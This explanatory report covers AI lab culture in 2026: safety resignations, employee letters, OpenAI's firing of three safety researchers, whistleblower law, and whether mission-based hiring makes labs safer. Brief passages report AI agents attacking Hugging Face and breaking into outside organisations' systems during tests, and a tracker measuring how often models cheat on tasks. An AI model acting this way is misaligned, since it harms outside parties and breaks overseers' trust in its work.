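Jacob Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved in May 2026 to Anthropic, which he thought was more transparent about safety. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, he told his bosses there about his worries and considered moving into a safety job, but concluded that even this "felt like being complicit in the race". On 8 September he announced his resignation on X and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ABC7's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

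Coxon found Anthropic's safety work sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of his interview with The Wall Street Journal. But he objected that no company could develop superhuman AI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He shared Anthropic's fear but rejected its founding bet, and he had presumably passed a culture interview only months earlier.

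The researcher had been at Anthropic for about four months, so he left without any shares if the company makes new employees wait a year for their first ones. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he was leaving the industry.

The resignation got lawmakers' attention. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described alarm on Capitol Hill within days, and Coxon testified before New York City Council on 5 October. Four days after the resignation, Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, but hundreds of lab employees had asked for something similar in July, so it is hard to tell how much difference Coxon made.

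Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over a different dispute. She feared that advertising in ChatGPT would give the company a reason to manipulate its users, as WSFL's *AI safety shake-up* describes. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, resigned the same week. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he gave no specific reason for leaving. It is therefore unclear whether he had lost an argument within the company.

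Bilal Chughtai left Google DeepMind's safety research in September. In Asianet Newsable's *Now, A Google AI Researcher Quits*, he warned that AI was improving much faster than people's ability to align it, and he called for an end to the "manic race" between companies. By early October David Robinson had left OpenAI, where he had led the writing of safety reports for new models. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes his complaint that the company was moving from launch to launch without enough care. Robinson's criticism is more useful to outsiders than Chughtai's, because he described the working habits behind the safety reports they rely on.

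### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher who had signed it, later counted 1,386 signatories. She guessed this was 8–10% of all frontier lab employees, which would put their total number at roughly 14,000 to 17,000.

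The signers warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research and that no company could realistically slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (full text in Clark, *Import AI 467*). They wanted the means to slow down if necessary, so someone who wanted to continue at full speed for now could also sign. Some press reports nevertheless described the request as a call for a slowdown.

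The signers' bosses also supported the demand. The chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence signed, as did senior scientists at several labs. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, that the world might at some point need to "pace the rate of AI advancement". An engineer therefore risked little by signing, and the number of signatures is better evidence of how common the worry is than of how freely staff can oppose management. The 90% or so who didn't sign may have disagreed, been too busy or thought that Washington would ignore the letter. By mid-September President Trump had dismissed fears of catastrophic AI as overblown, so the request had more support from the companies than from the government, to which it was addressed.

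Staff took a bigger risk earlier in 2026 when they opposed business their employers wanted. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter headed "We Will Not Be Divided", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They urged their companies to resist the US military's demands for looser limits on AI. Anthropic had already refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take its place.

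In May 2024 nearly 200 Google DeepMind employees, about 5% of the lab, signed a letter asking it to end its work for military organisations, Time later reported. Nobody seems to have lost a job over the letter, but in February 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to develop AI for weapons.

### Three firings at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026 OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had recently criticised the AI race in public. Balesni had written that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. On 11 September Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and "very happy" that he was allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*.

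Both sides agree that the dispute was partly about contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates dangerous AI capabilities. OpenAI had let METR investigate how its agents came to attack the software company Hugging Face in July, and Korbak was the technical contact. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he recalled being told, without details or anything in writing, that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. Balesni recalled being told that he talked too much to outside safety groups. Wang, by contrast, was fired over access to an executive's email, which she said she had originally needed for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove.

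OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising concerns. It said the three researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it had found a breach of trust beyond what their open letter described, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It would not say what the breach was, so outsiders cannot check either account. An employer can have good reasons to keep such details private, but an employer inventing a pretext would also benefit from withholding them.

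OpenAI has faced a similar accusation before. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had apparently advertised its Preparedness jobs on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name "leopold", says the company fired him on a pretext in 2024 after he took security worries to the board. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi points out that OpenAI did at least tell him explicitly which action he was fired for.

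Even a justified firing can frighten colleagues who don't know the reason for it. A safety researcher who emails METR every week now has to guess whether the problem was the emails, their contents or something unrelated. In their letter, the three fired employees asked OpenAI to clarify how staff may work with outside groups. They also asked it to keep its promise to embed independent safety assessors in the company and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and was finalising contracts with assessors.

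### Meta, xAI and staff who want less caution

Public dissent at Meta and xAI has been less about safety. Tijmen Blankevoort, a researcher leaving Meta's generative AI group in 2025, wrote an internal essay that The Information obtained. He described a culture of fear and said that many colleagues didn't know the group's mission. His account suggests that staff can be afraid even at a lab without a shared mission.

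Benjamin De Kraker resigned from xAI in February 2025 over a post ranking AI models by coding ability, which placed the company's unreleased Grok 3 below several OpenAI models. By his account, xAI told him to delete the post or lose his job. If so, the company had little tolerance for even mild public disagreement. Two xAI co-founders left within 24 hours of each other in February 2026. Entrepreneur magazine grouped them with researchers who had resigned over safety but gave no evidence that they left for that reason.

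Few lab employees have publicly complained that their company worries too much about the dangers of AI. The best-known sceptic was Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, who told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that talk of AI threatening humanity was "complete B.S." This opinion did him no harm at Meta, because its leaders had never made such fears central to the company. He had also long argued that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence, while Meta was investing heavily in them, and he later left to start his own company.

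The closest case at Anthropic is about China. Yao Shunyu, a researcher who left for Google DeepMind in 2025, wrote that Anthropic's hostile statements about China accounted for about 40% of his decision to leave. He wrote that he believed most people at Anthropic disagreed with the statements too.

Employees who find a lab too cautious may be more common than these cases suggest. An engineer who is tired of safety reviews can take a job at a faster-moving rival and describe it as a career move. Newspapers are unlikely to report his departure, and he is unlikely to be asked to testify. Anthropic's interview questions may also screen out some people with this view.

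### Does the best argument win at Anthropic?

Anthropic claims in its stock-market filing, quoted by Basu, that "the best argument wins" among its staff, regardless of volume or rank. The best public evidence for this is how Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied after Coxon resigned. He said Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade above 10%. He also said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Few companies would want a senior employee to write that, particularly while preparing for a stock-market listing.

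However, Hubinger agreed with the company's view that AI is extremely dangerous. He also thought Anthropic was trying its best, so his post doesn't show what happens to people who think it should stop. Coxon took that view to his bosses and left. Vendrov couldn't win his arguments and left too, and some former employees found their employer's view on existential risk hard to contradict. If Yao was right about his colleagues, the majority's opinion on China didn't change what the company said in public.

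Vendrov may have had the worse argument, as he half suspected at the time, so none of this proves that the best argument lost. The claim that the best argument wins is easiest to believe about technical questions, because a junior engineer who thinks a training method will fail can run an experiment and show everyone the result. Whether Anthropic should be in the race at all can't be settled by experiment. The founders, who made the original bet, mostly decide which argument about the company's strategy is best.

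### Reporting channels and whistleblower law

An employee who doesn't want to argue in public can usually report a concern to a manager, to the legal or compliance team, or through an anonymous hotline. OpenAI has a hotline and published its policy on raising concerns in 2024. Anthropic's safety policy of that year let staff report violations anonymously to the executive responsible for the policy. In the same policy, Anthropic promised not to use non-disparagement terms that would stop people from raising safety concerns in public. Anonymity may offer little protection in practice, because if only six people have seen a worrying test result, a manager can probably guess who reported it.

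California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made some of these protections compulsory. It bars frontier model developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly updates to directors.

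SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so Coxon, who trained models, would probably not have qualified. Older California law protects all employees who report illegal conduct, but a dangerous model may be legal. SB 53 also covers only reports made to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities, someone with authority over the employee or a colleague with the power to investigate, which excludes reports to METR, journalists or the public.

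Lena, the invented security engineer from earlier sections, said she would object to an unsafe release and then go to a regulator. SB 53 probably protects her if she works on preventing critical incidents and takes her concern to the Attorney General, but she loses that protection if she posts the same facts on X. If she can show that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

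Other laws fill some of the gaps. Since August 2026, the European Union's whistleblower rules have also covered reports of AI Act breaches. American law protects employees of public companies who report securities fraud, which could help someone at a listed lab who reports that it misled investors about a model's safety.

The New York City Council is considering a bill that would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that result from their reports, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. A reward would make up for some of what whistleblowers lose by speaking up, but it would also let companies question their motives. At the council's hearing, OpenAI policy executive Morgan Dwyer said the company already had strong policies against retaliation, according to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former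 Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. She also said she had not been involved in the decision to fire the three researchers.

### What silence can mean

Only a tiny fraction of lab employees have publicly opposed their employers. The rest may mostly agree with the company, settle their disagreements internally, or be afraid to speak out. The number of public critics is not enough to tell which. Suppose 200 people at a lab of 1,000 think it is reckless, and 1% of them dare to say so publicly. At another lab of the same size, 20 people think so, and 10% of them say so publicly. Each lab has two public critics, although the first has ten times as many employees who think it is reckless.

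A better clue is the difference between what people say under their own names and what they say when they feel safe. The anonymous OpenAI signatures on the 2024 letter suggest that some staff are afraid to speak openly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, in Indulgexpress, reports Coxon's claim that executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press but "express fear privately". If he is right, some people at the labs are hiding their agreement with the critics, though perhaps only to avoid sounding like cranks.

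There is also evidence of real internal debate, some of it from people with reason to deny it. In a letter disputing their dismissals from OpenAI, Wang, Korbak and Balesni wrote that until that week they could "raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and that this was part of what had made the company special, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They feared that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are right, OpenAI will have fewer public critics for a while and may look more united than before.

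## Does a shared mission make a lab safer or more dangerous?

A shared mission probably makes a lab more willing to make sacrifices for particular safety decisions and less willing to question whether it should be competing to build frontier AI at all. The labs' actions in 2026 fit this view but can't prove it, because competition, the law and engineering mistakes also explain much of their behaviour.

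### How a mission could make a lab safer

Anthropic's leaders are the main defenders of the optimistic view. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wants "a race to the top on safety". Anthropic would show that careful development can succeed commercially, and rivals would have to compete on safety too. Dario Amodei argues that a leading developer's safety advances eventually spread to other companies, according to ITHome, a Chinese technology site. A mission may also bring in people who would otherwise avoid the industry. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving a charitable funder, where he had led research on transformative AI, to help design Claude's character.

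For commitment to make a lab safer, staff have to act on it in several ways, and each can fail:

- They accept costly decisions. An engineer supports a three-month delay even though it may lower the value of her shares. This fails if the interview selected people who only sounded willing, or if every launch seems too important to delay.
- They notice when the company departs from its mission. They have to remember what it promised and see that a small change may be part of a larger one. People who joined last month may never have heard of the promise.
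- They guard secrets. Anthropic's stock-market filing warns that someone could take a job under a false identity to steal information, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A spy can learn to talk about the mission, so background checks and good security may matter more. Lena, the invented engineer who takes the best-paid job, could be very useful here.
- They resist commercial pressure. Vendrov recalled that an early Anthropic co-founder objected when the office served sushi, writing "We're not here to get rich and eat caviar", according to NDTV. But Vendrov also thought the company was putting products such as customer-support automation first, to pay for bigger models and more research. It is hard to resist commercial pressure when revenue pays for the mission.

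Whether staff can stop a dangerous launch depends heavily on the lab's leaders. Suppose a tester has to notice a problem, report it, persuade colleagues that a delay is worthwhile and get the leaders to agree. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, independently of the others, staff stop the launch 24% of the time (0.7⁴). If mission screening raised every step to 80%, they would stop it 41% of the time. But if the leaders agree only 20% of the time, staff who never fail at the first three steps would still stop it only 20% of the time.

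### How a mission could make a lab more dangerous

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) gives the clearest account of how good intentions could lead a lab to race. Shaya Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in about August 2026. Zarkesh accepts that the company selects altruistic people. If they believe that Anthropic will do more good than its rivals, they have an altruistic reason to keep it in the lead. A safety measure that might make it lose that lead then starts to look harmful.

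He thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first the company was unsure whether to make models more capable at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding up its advance, and eventually it saw pushing the frontier forward as desirable. Each change is fairly easy to defend to someone who accepted the one before.

A shared mission can also leave assumptions about rivals unchecked. While he worked at Anthropic, Zarkesh described its culture as a "hive mind", ITHome reports. He now worries that the company has an incentive to take a gloomy view of OpenAI's intentions, because it justifies pushing ahead by saying it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. Jacob Coxon, who also left Anthropic in 2026, told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" that helped to justify racing. He also said he had not seen the company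 compromise safety to outlast its competitors. Research on groupthink gives this worry only modest support, but both men drew on their own experience of the company.

People who think of themselves as the responsible ones may also discount criticism from outside. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published "MisAnthropic", a statement accusing the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while retreating from its commitments. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, the signers included people who want AI to advance faster and people who want it to slow down. A committed employee could easily dismiss one group as reckless and the other as naive, even though both groups agreed about her employer. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA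 segura'* (2026) points out that the statement attacks the company's conduct and is not a technical test of its models. One signer, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded a rival lab.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, went further, telling Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". His account is second-hand, and he didn't say how many researchers he meant.

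Companies also race for money and prestige, so anyone who argues that a shared mission makes a lab more dangerous has to explain what the mission adds. Meta spent enormous sums to catch up without recruiting people on a mission to save the world. A mission could add a moral reason to continue, which might persuade people who would have refused to race for profit. Yet Zarkesh and Coxon had both joined a company that screens for mission, and both cared enough to leave and criticise it publicly. A lab that hired only for skill and ambition might have had fewer such critics.

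### Mythos and the Pentagon

Anthropic's best-known sacrifices of 2026 support the optimistic view somewhat less than they first appear to. Axios noted that it is unclear whether limiting access to Mythos cost the company any revenue. By the summer, the government was also imposing limits. *US Federal Government And Anthropic* (Harris and Cho) reports that the Commerce Department put export controls on two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from 12 to 30 June. OpenAI also limited the preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Only the original Mythos restriction could therefore reveal much about Anthropic's own values.

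The Pentagon dispute is better evidence, because rivals took work that Anthropic lost. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow two of these uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It called the first a violation of fundamental rights and said current models weren't reliable enough for the second. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk, which can also stop military contractors from using its products. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from Google, xAI and six other companies on its classified systems.

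Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million, or about 0.6% of the $35 billion in revenue that thezvi gives for the year to September 2026. The designation threatened far more revenue, because many of Anthropic's customers also work for the government. Anthropic's leaders did not know in February that refusing would make Claude more popular, so the refusal was a real risk.

It is less clear that the staff's beliefs explain why Anthropic acted on its objections. Google reached its agreement despite the "We Will Not Be Divided" letter. The signers were a small share of the staff at Google and OpenAI, but their letter suggests that many people at other labs shared Anthropic's objections and lacked leaders who would act on them.

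The law may make such refusals rarer. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a judge in California ruled that one of the designations was "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld another, made under a different statute. The judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation, even if Anthropic had no hostile motive (Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials have asked the court to reconsider, arguing that no company can keep its safety promises if the Pentagon can punish any safeguard it dislikes (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). If the ruling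 stands, a lab with firm limits could keep losing government work to labs without them, whatever its staff believe.

Anthropic's two limits also leave many uses unrestricted. The Washington Post reported a link between Anthropic's technology and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 girls. Dario Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human made the final decision (Krishan, 2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*). An employee could be proud that the company kept to its limits and still be horrified by what they permitted.

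### The abandoned promise to pause

Three days before Trump's order, Anthropic abandoned a much broader limit. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy used if-then rules. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company needed stronger safeguards before going further, even if that meant pausing while rivals continued. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the February 2026 version the policy's most significant update yet. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and introduces public safety goals that the company will grade itself on but does not treat as hard commitments.

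Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that it was high. Anthropic also said that the US government had become less interested in safety rules, and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for a single company to implement. In the policy, quoted by PC Gamer, the company warns that if one careful developer paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

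This closely resembles the reasoning Zarkesh describes, in which people who want to prevent harm conclude that they must stay in the race. It did not come only from employees who had joined for the money. One advocate of the change, Holden Karnofsky, had co-founded Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made the original commitments.

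The change is also in tension with the question about worthless stock in Anthropic's culture interview. The company dropped the promise most likely to make it stop work for safety reasons, so a candidate could fairly ask the interviewer the same question.

However, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). These companies hire very differently, so competition is a more likely explanation than anything peculiar to Anthropic's staff. Leaders outside Anthropic also fear the technology. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously (Axios, 2026, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). Fortune (2026) reported that he favours both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for every company.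 OpenAI and Anthropic are both still racing, even though leaders at both labs fear the race.

Anthropic may yet do more on its own than it indicated in its filing. On 2 December, Amodei announced several measures to slow development of its next model for safety reasons, according to ITHome. These measures would be stronger evidence of commitment if they lasted a long time and the company kept to them even if a rival took the lead.

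### When tests reached real systems

The accidents of 2026 are weak evidence about how staff beliefs affect safety, because labs that hired very differently had similar accidents. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests. Models from Meta and Google also reached outside systems in tests disclosed that year.

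A committed tester can still connect a test to the internet by mistake. The labs were giving agents hacking tasks, plenty of time and tools that worked on real computers, so a fault in the barriers around a test could have real victims. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who is very critical of the companies, blames agents that run for days without supervision, have few checks on their actions and are programmed never to give up. Outsiders can't easily verify how each lab built its agents, but his explanation would apply equally whether or not the staff believed in their lab's mission.

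Staff who worry about AI agents escaping will probably check the barriers more carefully before an accident, and may look harder afterward for signs that something went wrong. If so, a careful lab could report more incidents than a careless one that never searched its records. A count of disclosed incidents therefore can't show which lab is safest.

Afterwards, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. The lab without a separate culture interview was therefore also willing to pause. Neither case is a good test of lasting restraint, because both companies had just had embarrassing accidents and faced angry politicians. A pause of several months before anything went wrong would have been stronger evidence.

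### What the Safety Index can show

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, regularly asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies. For the latest AI Safety Index, from July 2026, seven reviewers assessed nine companies on 37 indicators in areas such as risk assessment, governance and plans for preventing an existential catastrophe. The table shows the results alongside what outsiders know about hiring at these companies, but leaves out Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral. The scores are out of 4 and come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

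| Lab | Index result | Apparent screening for values |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | Culture interview for every hire |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | Interest in the mission, judged during other interviews |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | Beliefs about AGI, in one safety team |
| Meta | Fourth of nine | None found |
| SpaceXAI | F (0.65) | None in its published process |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | Shared but unwritten values, according to its founder |

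Labs that screen more for mission appear to get better safety grades. DeepSeek is an exception, and its staff seem to share curiosity and openness more than a fear of catastrophe. Hiring people with shared values can't be expected to make a lab safer if those values aren't about safety.

Nine companies are far too few to isolate the effect of hiring. Anthropic would have had a one in nine chance of coming first in a random ranking. The companies also differ in country, size, age, products, funding, leadership, legal duties and openness. A statistical model that included those eight differences could fit nine scores perfectly even if none of them mattered, so it could not show whether hiring had an effect. Founders who fear AI may introduce both a culture interview and a detailed safety policy, in which case the two would occur together without one causing the other.

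The Index relies on published material and companies' survey answers, so labs score better if they explain themselves well. The reviewers may also recognise good practice more readily when staff describe it in the language of the AI safety community. The evidence stops at 3 June, before most of that summer's disclosures. Even the best grade is mediocre, and no company scored above C- on existential safety.

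The labs rank in a different order on tests of the models themselves. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched a tracker in December 2026 that measures how models behave as agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on tasks least often, at 0.8%, compared with 4.1% for two of Anthropic's models. Google's newest models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in text. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, though Gray Swan says it controls its own findings. Values interviews might affect a lab's policies more than they affect how often its models cheat.

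### Joseph Rotblat and the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, shows that people can keep pursuing a shared mission after the original reason for it is gone. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, joined the project at Los Alamos in 1944 because he feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. Late that year he learned that Germany had given up its own attempt, and he left. He is usually described as the only scientist to quit the project on moral grounds. His former colleagues kept working even after Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test.

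In a 1985 essay about leaving the Manhattan Project, Joseph Rotblat recalled that many of the scientists who stayed were curious to find out whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and others worried about their careers. Most of these motives would be familiar at a frontier AI lab. Some scientists objected without leaving. In July 1945, Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues, mostly in Chicago, petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering it terms of surrender, but they had no power to stop the project.

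Los Alamos also shows why commitment is a poor guarantee of secrecy. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall gave the Soviet Union information about the bomb, largely out of conviction, but for a different cause from their employer's.

The Manhattan Project is an imperfect comparison. It was a secret government programme in wartime, and its scientists had no shares in it and no rival American project to join. Rotblat agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, whereas Coxon made the reasons public. The project's recruiters chose physicists for their ability and did not hold values interviews, so the case offers little evidence on whether screening helps. Rotblat also had only one rival to fear, and its failure removed his reason for being there. A lab racing several companies and China may never reach a point where everyone agrees that its reason for racing has gone.

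### What would make either argument stronger?

Employees' commitment is more useful when someone with no stake in a launch can stop it. Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the votes on most matters, so employees' main options are to persuade them or leave. The Future of Life Institute complains that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without executives' agreement. In such a company, a tester who cares about safety may do excellent work that her bosses ignore, and her presence might even make the launch look more responsible than it is.

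The effect of a shared mission also depends on whether it names a limit that people can recognise. Staff can check whether a contract permits mass surveillance, but they can't check a promise to make the transition to powerful AI go safely in the same way, because one sincere person may think it requires a pause and another that it requires winning. The old scaling policy named limits, but the company often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed them. A useful limit therefore needs a test that people agree on beforehand, and someone to decide what happens if the result is ambiguous.

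Outside checks matter most where staff share an assumption. Anthropic's revised policy requires external review of its risk reports only in certain circumstances, and in February the company said its current models didn't yet need it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* has since asked lawmakers to require frontier developers to use at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has begun to allow "at least some form of embedded evaluators". These evaluators can check whether a test was properly isolated or a safety result was worse than the company claimed. They will be less help if the lab chooses only evaluators who share its beliefs, or if employees are afraid to talk to them, as some at OpenAI may be after the company fired three safety researchers.

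## How can a lab select for commitment and keep disagreement?

A lab can score candidates on what they did when honesty went against their interests, and ignore their opinions about AI. It also has to give people a way to act on their disagreements after they join. Psychologists have tested several parts of this design, but no lab appears to have published a test of the whole.

### Asking about conduct

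The lab first has to decide what behaviour it wants. "Commitment to the mission" is too vague to score, but two interviewers can probably agree on whether a candidate "reports a safety problem even when doing so is against her own interests". An engineer who thinks AGI is fifty years away can do that as well as one who expects it next year.

The question "Do you believe that advanced AI could cause human extinction?" rewards candidates for a forecast, and they can easily guess the preferred answer. A lab could instead ask, "Tell me about a time when you found a problem that people at work didn't want to hear about. What did you do, and what happened to you afterwards?" Every interviewer would ask the same follow-up questions about facts that other people could confirm. Fixed follow-ups probably reveal less about the preferred answer than improvised ones.

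Interviewers would then compare the answer with written descriptions, which psychologists call anchors. A scale might look like this:

| Score | What the candidate did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hid the problem | Deleted a failed test because the demonstration was the next day |
| 2 | Mentioned it once, then dropped it | Told her manager, who said not to worry |
| 3 | Reported it with evidence to someone who could act | Sent the head of testing a written account of the flaw |
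| 4 | Did the same and persisted at real cost | Lost a bonus for refusing to approve the product |
| 5 | Did the same and checked whether she was wrong | Asked a colleague who disagreed to repeat the test first |
| No score | Never faced such a problem | Came straight from a doctorate |

The top score requires some self-doubt because otherwise the scale would favour people who quarrel with every boss. Candidates without a score need another question, perhaps about a mistake they found in their own work after handing it in, since almost everyone has found one.

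Lena, the invented security engineer from earlier sections, could score 4 if she had risked her job to delay an unsafe product. She might still fail a question about her motives, since she takes whichever job pays best. A lab that wanted to reject her would have to explain why her interest in money mattered more than her record.

Two people should score each answer independently. If two raters' scores correlate at .5, their average would correlate at about .67 with the average from a similar pair. With three raters in each group, the correlation would be .75, so adding a third rater improves reliability about half as much as adding a second.

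The lab should also stop asking candidates when AGI will arrive or whether governments should pause its development, which would avoid some legal risk. For a job that involves planning for AGI, an interviewer can ask what the candidate would test first if AGI were three years away, and then if it were thirty. Anthropic could move its question about worthless stock to a conversation after the job offer. New employees would still learn that colleagues discuss such sacrifices, but a rehearsed answer wouldn't help anyone get hired.

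Rewarding enthusiasm for a lab's practices can mislead other companies too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi worries that candidates may cite such a practice because Anthropic requires cultural fit. If so, its rivals would get a false idea of what attracts people.

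### A veto or a vote

Failing Anthropic's culture interview reportedly almost always ends an application. A panel would make different mistakes. In the earlier invented example, an interviewer passed 80% of committed candidates and 30% of the others. Suppose some committed candidates are also outspoken sceptics about AI risk, and each interviewer has a 60% chance of mistaking their disagreement for indifference. If interviewers make their mistakes independently, the results are as follows:

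| Who decides | Committed candidates wrongly rejected | Uncommitted candidates wrongly passed | Committed sceptics wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One interviewer | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| Three interviewers, each with a veto | 49% | 3% | 94% |
| A majority of three | 10% | 22% | 65% |

Giving every interviewer a veto keeps out nearly all uncommitted people, but it also keeps out half the committed ones. A majority vote halves the mistakes about ordinary committed candidates but slightly increases those about sceptics, because voting corrects occasional misjudgements but reinforces a prejudice that most of the panel shares. At least one interviewer should therefore come from outside the circle that built the team, and anyone who votes to reject a candidate should cite something the candidate did.

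A sensible compromise would be to allow a veto for evidence of dishonesty, such as hiding a failed test, and to average the panel's scores for everything else. Nathan Kuncel and colleagues reported in 2013 that formulas combining applicants' scores predicted job performance considerably better than experts' overall judgements of the same information.

### Looking beyond friends of the team

A fair panel can only choose among people who apply, so besides asking staff for referrals, a lab could approach people who investigate air accidents, inspect hospitals or audit banks. It could also describe the work in its adverts without asking applicants to accept a view about AGI.

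Managers could also list what a team lacks before they write the job advert. A testing team of six machine-learning researchers may be excellent at designing experiments but have nobody who has worked out why an organisation ignored a warning. An accident investigator could bring that experience, and would probably question different assumptions.

Hiring someone for her scepticism would be a mistake, because it is still a test of belief and colleagues may see objecting as her job.

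### Sincere and assigned dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared people who really disagree with devil's advocates, who are asked to argue the other side. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one experiment in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant learned that two others also preferred a low award. A third person either agreed or argued for a high award. When the third person dissented, some participants believed the opinion was sincere, and others knew that the experimenter had asked for it.

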